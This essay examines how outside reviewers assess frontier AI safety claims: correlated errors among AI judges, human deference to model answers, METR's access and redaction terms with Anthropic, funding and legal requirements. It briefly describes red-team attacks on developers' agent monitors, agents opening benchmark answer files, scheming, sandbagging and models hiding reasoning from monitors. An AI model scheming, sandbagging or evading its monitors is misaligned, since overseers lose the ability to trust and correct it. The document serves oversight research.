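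Intelligence agencies also train analysts in structured techniques. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which is meant to prevent confirmation bias. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested the technique in 2019 by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts trained in it also skipped some of the steps. AI reviewers shouldn't adopt the technique just because it is well known or looks rigorous.

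### The small world of AI reviewers

People who review safety claims about advanced AI have several reasons to think alike, one of which is that there are few of them. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* described METR's reviews of Anthropic as the closest work known to its authors. Jurkovic and Barnes signed both the March and October reviews. If METR has a blind spot, its five reviews may well share it.

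People also move between developers, funders and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Ajeya Cotra came to METR from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research. Shared funders can narrow a field without pressuring anyone, by supporting people who already find the same questions important. But staff movement also has benefits, because a reviewer who has worked at a developer is more likely to know what to ask about training.

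A claim can also pass from an essay into a developer's argument and then into reviewers' expectations without anyone testing it. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument guarded against this by checking Cotra's 2022 report, and found that it supported less than DeepMind had claimed. Tracing evidence therefore helps correct false agreement as well as bad measurement.

False agreement could develop under these conditions, but they do not show that it has. A direct test would copy Pier's design. Two or more teams would review the same safety case without contact with each other, and an organiser would compare the teams' lists of faults from before and after each team's discussion.

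The DeepMind review shows how much a single team can do to keep its members' judgments independent. The six reviewers worked alone at several points, not only at the first reading. For instance, each separately considered why DeepMind might have published its argument, and together they came up with 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They also advise reviewers to form their own view of the remaining risks before reading the developer's.

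The reviewers were only partly independent. They had all studied the same method the week before they read DeepMind's paper, so they probably looked for similar faults. They also recommend that the most experienced member lead the team, sort through everyone's first doubts and assign the work. This is efficient, but it gives one person great influence over which doubts the team pursues, and the evidence for groupthink is strongest on the role of leadership.

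At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to their original doubts and found four significant ones that nobody had developed. One was that DeepMind had considered only whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to. Another was that DeepMind had treated the ability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part. The reviewers say they might have developed these points with more time. A group can also drop a point because only one member thought of it, but the account of the first reading doesn't record who raised what, so it's unclear whether that happened here. Any review team could go back to its first list as a precaution, and doing so takes little effort.

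### When agreement is good evidence

Competent reviewers should agree when a claim is true and the evidence for it is clear, so suspicion of agreement can go too far. A panel that always produced a dissenter would be less informative. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement between reviewers' separate assessments of proposals before they met, so their meetings cannot have caused the agreement. Shared training still could have, but the simplest explanation is that the reviewers saw the same merits in the same proposals.

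Agreement is the strongest evidence when people reach it separately and from different evidence. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because of evidence from outside the company's report, and it rejected several of the company's arguments. A reviewer who was just deferring would probably have accepted the arguments too. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November about the warning threshold for automated research, and a reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence when that reviewer has shown a willingness to disagree.

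## Whether AI models can serve as independent reviewers

AI models seem well suited to giving separate judgements, which are hard to get from a human panel. An organiser can run a model 100 times on the same safety case without any run seeing the others' conclusions, so the runs can't influence each other the way human reviewers do when they defer to a confident colleague or avoid a quarrel. But all 100 runs share whatever mistakes the model learned in training, and another company's model may share many of them too.

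### What AI reviewers do well

AI reviewers are fast and cheap. The AI conference AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, and every paper that reached full review got one AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed all 22,977 of these papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It did not give scores or replace any human reviewers.

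In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in spotting technical errors. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These answers suggest that AI and human reviewers make different mistakes, and a panel gains most from a member whose mistakes differ from the others'. But the survey was voluntary, and only 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

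AI reviewers can also read material that people don't have time to read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that testing an AI agent can take 100 million to a billion tokens (words or parts of words) per task. They built AI scanners that search transcripts for four kinds of flaw, such as broken tools or answers left where the agent could find them. The scanners found flaws in five widely used benchmarks, and people then verified those flaws. Random manual checks would probably have missed some of them. The scanners missed other flaws, and their performance varied a lot between benchmarks.

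An outside reader is less attached to the work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes an AI auditor for benchmarks, suggests that designers fixate on their own solution and don't notice what their instructions leave out.

### Nine judges and about two votes

The main argument against panels of AI reviewers is that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

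Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula for correlated reviewers, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent reviewers. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more alike.

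Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. Ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Human panels of similar size were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. The three models averaged 92 per cent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five much weaker models averaged 66 per cent accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

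Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the 0.56 correlation. If 3 per cent of the official answers were wrong and all three models answered those questions correctly, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for their main panel of weaker models. This is weaker evidence about the strongest models, because they make so few errors that a handful of wrong labels has a larger effect.

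Models can also fail together because they all lack the same evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions concerned a document that none of the models had received. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for the average model and 90.5 per cent for the best, so a vote is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best.

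AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Combining models can still help. Brenne and Meske (2026) found in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* that pooling repeated runs and different models consistently reduced error on eight estimation tasks. This is compatible with the other results because averaging removes errors that vary from run to run but leaves those that every run shares.

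### Checking a model that is usually right

A person who checks a model's answer may not remove its errors either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this as a problem for scalable oversight, the attempt to have people or weaker models supervise more capable AI systems.

In a preliminary study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who only chatted with it were right 69 per cent of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for both options scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

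The main study involved 106 freelancers in Britain and 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking each of its answers.

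People with the suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time and people without them 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who had accepted every answer would have scored 75 per cent and saved about 16 hours of research.

On average, people became more confident in the wrong answers after doing research that should have exposed them. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant, who was wrong, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The suggestions for finding mistakes came from the same model that had made them, and experts thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions attached to wrong answers would point a layperson in the right direction.

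Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, those who chatted longer did worse. This suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that stops helping once the model is better than they are on every topic.

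These results cover simple procedures, two-option questions and laypeople working in specialist fields. Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little from them about scalable oversight in general. An experienced virologist checking a model's account of a laboratory test would have a much better chance of noticing an error than a layperson. Today's models are also far more accurate than GPT-4, so people have fewer errors to find but more reason to stop looking.

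### Doubts written by a model

Reviewers can ask a model to raise doubts about a claim instead of giving a verdict on it. They can check each doubt themselves, so they don't have to trust the model to benefit from the good ones, though they will waste some time on the bad ones.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined 171 defeaters (specific doubts about a step of an argument) that GPT-4 had written for an earlier project. The defeaters concerned the safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two people had rated how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered, giving 2 for a specific and reasonable explanation, 1 for a generic one and 0 for a missing or unusable one. One defeater was that the collider relied entirely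 on a single system to detect dangerous beam loss. It received 2 for "what" and "where" but 1 for "why", because its reason was too broad.

The raters gave most of the defeaters good marks but often disagreed about which ones should get them. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, one rater gave the top mark to 55 of 75 and the other to 50. They agreed on the mark for only 42 of the 75, about as many as expected by chance. Across both safety cases and all three parts, agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

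Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate the "what" and "why" parts of defeaters. They trained it mostly on defeaters where the two human raters had agreed, and tested it on 92 where the raters had disagreed on at least one part. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1, but this seems to count a match with either rater, which is easy to achieve when one gave a 1 and the other a 2. Compared with one rater at a time, the software scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings, so it approved nearly everything.

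The software used BERT, a language model much older than current ones, and a current model might imitate the raters better. But the ratings measure how well a defeater is written, not whether the doubt it raises is justified. A better test would be to investigate the defeaters and count how many cause engineers to change the system or its safety case.

### What a council of models leaves out

When several models each produce a list of doubts, somebody has to combine the lists. Krishnan tested three ways of combining models' answers in *LLM councils show groupthink* (2026), using 16 open-ended prompts, half of them strategy tasks and half writing tasks. In the first, a fourth model merged the answers. In the second, a council of models reviewed one another's answers before a chair wrote the final version. In the third, a selector picked one answer and discarded the rest.

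Krishnan used a model to split the answers into separate ideas. Two AI judges then identified the good ones without knowing where each idea came from. The council kept 24 per cent of the good ideas that only one model had raised, and about a third of those raised by several. Merging kept 22 per cent of the single-model ideas, and the selector kept 37 per cent, close to the third that a random choice among three answers would keep. One of the lost ideas was to repair damaged customer data by asking people to confirm doubtful details when they next logged in.

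In a safety review, the lost idea could be a serious flaw that only one reviewer noticed. But the experiment is weak evidence of groupthink. It was small, few of the good ideas were shared, and no people rated the ideas. Any summary has to leave something out, and a chair may reasonably prefer an idea that several models reached separately. Krishnan also did not measure whether models gave way under pressure. *GILCID*, a framework for studying groups of AI agents, is meant to measure this. An organiser can avoid the loss by keeping each model's original list next to the summary.

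### When an AI reviewer adds information

An organiser can test whether a model adds anything to a human panel by having both judge claims whose truth is already known. Suppose the panel gets 20 of 100 claims wrong and the model gets 10 wrong. Their agreement is more reliable if they share fewer of these errors.

| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2 | 9 |
| Both right | 72 | 79 |
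| Total agreed verdicts | 74 | 88 |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 2.7% | 10.2% |

If human reviewers and the model make unrelated errors, their agreement is much better evidence than either verdict alone. If they mostly make the same errors, they agree more often, but the verdicts they agree on are wrong about as often as the model's own verdicts.

Hossain and colleagues recommend a trial of this kind. Their methods needed about 100 trusted examples, but safety reviews have few settled cases, so organisers would probably have to plant errors in sound arguments, much as the AAAI-26 team did with published papers. Organisers would also need to repeat the trial for new models or a different kind of claim.

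Using models from several companies is a poor substitute for such a trial. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as leading models from the same company. Adding five weak models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strongest models alone. Giving a strong model different evidence is usually better than adding a weak model that reads the same summary.

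An AI reviewer is most likely to repeat an error when it resembles the model that made the error. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges favour models similar to themselves. A developer's own model is therefore a poor choice as the only AI reviewer of that developer's risk report.

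The organiser can use two simple tests to check whether a model is responding to the evidence. The first is to reverse an important result in a copy of the safety case, which should change the verdict. The second is to change only the style, which should leave the verdict the same. Some AI reviewers would fail the second test. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had a model rewrite research papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. A developer could polish a risk report in the same way.

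The safest contributions from an AI reviewer are those that people can check without trusting it. If a scanner points to the line in a transcript where an agent opened the answer file, anyone can check that line, even if the scanner shares blind spots with other models. But the value of a report that the scanner found nothing depends on how often the scanner misses such problems.

For verdicts that are harder to check, some panel members should never see the model's answer. Writing down a first opinion before seeing it is not enough protection. All the participants in Recchia's main study did so before they read GPT-4's answer, and their research still made them more confident in its mistakes.

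## Who controls access, money and publication

The developer decides what a reviewer, human or AI, can examine and publish. People who favour working with developers on these terms argue that cooperation yields evidence nobody could get any other way. For example, in early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

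Developers give such access to people they trust with secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to the model by a codename. This caution is reasonable because in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys, though only for public models, and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

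Critics reply that the public cannot rely on a review that the developer can stop, edit or defund. Suppose outsiders write 100 reviews, of which 70 are favourable and 30 are damning, and developers block half of the damning ones. Readers then see 85 reviews, 82 per cent of them favourable, and get too favourable an impression even if every published review is honest. A reviewer who fears a veto may also soften the draft, even if the developer never blocks a review.

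### How METR's terms changed

Anthropic had a general right to veto the review that METR published in May 2026, and a right to redact sensitive information from it, but used neither. Work began on 6 March, and METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, so Anthropic knew what the criticism was before it decided whether to allow publication. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had vetoed the review, people could have asked why it hadn't appeared. METR hoped to limit the company's control to redactions in future, but Anthropic still had a veto over METR's short review in October.

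METR also reviews the redactions that developers make in their own reports, which is useful because ordinary readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. In March it read the five passages that Anthropic removed from its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR asked what kind of information was missing, whether the stated reason was right, whether the redaction fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and taught the public little, although part of one could have been published with little downside. It accepted the stated reason for four passages, which Anthropic had removed to protect intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR thought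 the stated reason should also mention operational security.

The companies that took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But each company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its private information. The report names four participants, and readers cannot know whether a fifth withdrew because it disliked the direction of the exercise. In that respect the terms were worse than those of the May review, which allowed METR to say that a review was under way.

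The companies could also redact or anonymise their private information. METR noted these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

For its autumn study of AI research at Anthropic, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind those conclusions, and METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

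| Engagement | Could the company stop publication? | What could it redact? | What could readers learn about its use of these powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 review of Anthropic's report | Yes | Sensitive information | That a review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No, but it could withdraw early | Its own non-public information | Nothing about withdrawals; redactions only if METR thought them highly relevant |
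| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Not the overall conclusions | Any non-public information | That redactions existed, and whether the findings depended on them |

Over the year, developers lost some of their power to block METR's conclusions but kept most of their control over the evidence. That control would be nearly as useful to a developer with something to hide, because a conclusion without its evidence is easy to dismiss and other researchers cannot build on it.

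### What METR left out to stay on good terms

METR writes in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

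METR still stands by its conclusions, and some of these choices would be defensible even if it had been under no pressure. A careful reviewer should drop an accusation that is both weak and irrelevant. But METR would presumably have been more willing to publish a weak, irrelevant compliment, and many small choices like this could make a report more favorable than the evidence supports. Avoiding comparisons does clearer harm, because METR found that monitoring quality varied between companies, and a customer or regulator would want to know which company was worst.

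One reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was a fair description in the spring, when a company could end the relationship and lose little. It may be less true now that developers have publicly promised to give evaluators access, since a company that cut off METR would have to explain why.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

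METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is the best test so far of what voluntary access can achieve. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to stop it. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

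The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of its training efficiency and computing use, and figures on staff numbers, code written and spending on AI agents. It also shared internal surveys and documents about research AI had done by itself. METR interviewed key staff about 15 times, on a wide range of topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. METR believed that the two employees who worked most closely with it were the two who knew most about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes.

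METR's central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. By this measure, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is rightly wider than the statistical confidence interval, which does not cover the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. METR also warned that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make later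 progress look faster by comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Part of the evidence came from informal polls and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

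A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If half of the work behind a new model becomes 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, does not speed up, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. People may also overestimate their gains, and METR called the self-reports difficult to interpret. Six months earlier, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on its staff's impressions of a model.

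METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would hold back progress within 12 months, but this is the least secure of its findings. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and might have changed again with another month of work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions some disagreement within the METR team.

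The study could not have been done well without inside access. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the access changed the reviewers' minds, which is some reassurance that they did not just find what they expected to find.

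### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published what was left on 5 November.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many of them matched McCandlish's own. According to the statement, details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made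 the right trade-off, though Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold summary figures. If Anthropic has found a way to train models with half the computing power, nobody worried about the pace of AI should want it in a public report. But a rival would learn nothing useful from Anthropic's private estimate of its own speed-up, which the public version of its August report also left out. METR said that the August report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic was also planning to go public later that month, so it had strong commercial reasons for secrecy, whether or not secrecy made anyone safer.

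When it announced the study, METR wrote that the public must "rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Readers have to trust that the hidden evidence exists and supports the conclusions, and that Anthropic did not withhold anything that would have changed them. They also have to trust METR's interpretation, not only its honesty. In the text of the study, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together, so another competent team might have read the same 100 pages differently.

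METR did what it could within the terms by publishing a table of the important kinds of evidence that showed which ones it could discuss. The benchmark trend also stayed in the published version, so outsiders can argue about the 1.9 figure. They can do much less to check the claims about causes and bottlenecks, which matter more for what happens next.

A second team could check the unpublished material by reading the full report under the same secrecy agreement and saying whether it reached the same conclusions. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. Either step would address the worry about misinterpretation without giving competitors details they could use.

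### Evaluators with a desk at the company

On 12 September, midway through METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. He named METR as a suitable evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of giving evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI promised a similar scheme. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to conduct independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports.

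Developers and evaluators found it harder to agree on the terms of access than on the principle. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible during the talks.

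Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. McCandlish stressed that this arrangement is separate from the November study, which began earlier and on looser terms for the company.

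Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits to reviewers. Excluding customer data is easy to justify, but the other two exclusions could matter more than they seem to. Companies often call in lawyers after a serious incident, and the frankest account of what went wrong may then be privileged. Reviewers also rely on reading a model's written reasoning, so they would need to know if a developer changed the architecture in a way that let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

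Anthropic is planning three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, and its task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic had just discovered an 11-month gap in its filters in this area, so the company has kept the most control over a review of one of its most embarrassing subjects. A careless report on biological weapons could help someone build one, but a right to redact would deal with that danger without a right to block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

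METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Those inspectors are more independent, because they work for the state and the bank cannot choose them or ask them to leave. Experts told Reuters that evaluators' independence remains a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

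### How evaluators pay their staff

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, so no single developer could put it out of business by cancelling a contract. It also cannot accept gifts made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Its donors include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

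However, AI companies give METR large amounts of free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. METR discloses this, and the free use does not pay anyone's salary. But a developer that fell out with METR could withdraw both the free use and the privileged access, and METR would find it hard to replace either with donors' money. Independent funding therefore does more to protect an evaluator from being influenced by payments than from losing access.

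Several of METR's donors give specifically because they worry about advanced AI, and they might be less willing to keep funding it if its reports found nothing alarming for years. METR has so far agreed with each of Anthropic's overall risk ratings, which suggests that its donors' worries have not determined its conclusions.

Not all of Anthropic's chosen evaluators will be funded the way METR is. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or receive funding from it. The organisations Anthropic is working with include Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. A consultancy wants to please its clients and may hope to win other work from a developer or its customers, so a ban on direct funding would not remove every conflict of interest.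 Financial auditors have the same problem, since the companies they check usually pay them. Regulators manage it by restricting what else auditors may sell to those companies, but there are no such rules yet for AI evaluators.

### Stating how much access a verdict rests on

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by Brundage and colleagues from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), recommends that every audit state how much confidence the auditor's access can justify. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the better outside reviews of today, in which the auditor has to take many of the company's statements on trust. At higher levels the auditor sees more private information, examines the whole organisation and relies less on what the company says. The highest level is continuous verification meant to hold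 up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The levels would make it harder to pass off a shallow review as a deep one. "Outside experts found the risk to be low" could describe a review based on four days with a model or a year inside the company, and a buyer or an insurer would treat the two alike. METR's May review, which relied on documents and Anthropic's answers to questions, would probably rank near the bottom. METR's embedded team could rank higher if the excluded categories do not matter.

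An access level describes what auditors could have found, but they may still miss it, as some well-equipped searchers did in the experiments with planted faults. Deep access also doesn't help readers much if the evidence isn't published. In its November study, METR had enough access for a fairly confident verdict, but the public received only part of the reasons for it. A review's label would be more informative if it stated the auditor's access and the reader's access separately.

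### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests.

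Under the code, a developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for suitable evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators should also have appropriate access under the code, but the term isn't defined, so a developer and an evaluator could both cite the code in a dispute over access.

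The developer sends its full report on the model, along with any available reports by outside evaluators, to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary. This partly solves the problem with METR's November study, because officials can read material that is withheld from competitors. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, so these evaluators do not depend on the company's goodwill.

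California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside review, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

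SB 53 has a sensible rule about redactions. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This gives companies a reason to redact honestly, because an investigator may later compare the two versions. The rule covers only documents that the law requires developers to publish, so it doesn't apply to a report like METR's, which exists only because a company agreed to it.

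No federal law in the United States requires outside review of frontier models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and could not deploy an advanced system unless they complied. The bill would end developers' power to refuse access or choose their reviewers. Officials in a department that also manages nuclear weapons, and is used to secrecy, would then decide how much the public could read.

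## How to tell whether a review was rigorous

Good access and secure funding make a good review possible but don't guarantee one. A customer or regulator has four ways to judge whether the reviewers did the work well: examining the procedure, having a second team repeat the review, testing how many known faults the reviewers catch, and comparing their verdict with later events. None is enough by itself. A team can complete every step of a good procedure and still miss the most important fault, and two teams can make the same mistake.

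### Rating the procedure

*AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) is one of the best-known tools for rating systematic reviews in medicine. An assessor answers 16 questions about how the reviewers worked, such as whether they fixed their methods in advance and whether two people extracted the data. If the review doesn't contain enough information to answer a question, the assessor answers "no".

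Seven of the 16 points in AMSTAR 2, a checklist for appraising systematic reviews, are critical. A review with at most one minor weakness is rated high confidence, and one with more than one minor weakness is rated moderate. One critical flaw lowers the rating to low, and two or more lower it to critically low. Shea and colleagues advise against adding up the answers, because a good total can hide a serious flaw.

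Under the medical rule, unlike in METR's grading of developers' reports, a critical flaw counts even if the conclusion is probably true. This makes the medical rule more useful for deciding whether to trust the same method next time.

All seven critical points have a rough equivalent for AI claims.

| Critical point in AMSTAR 2 | Equivalent for an AI claim |
|---|---|
| Methods fixed in advance | Reviewers write down the exact claim, and what would count against it, before they see results |
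| Adequate search for studies | They look for evidence the developer did not supply |
| Reasons for excluding studies | They list the tests and incidents they set aside, and explain why |
| Risk of bias in each study | They check each test for construct validity, evaluation awareness and sandbagging |
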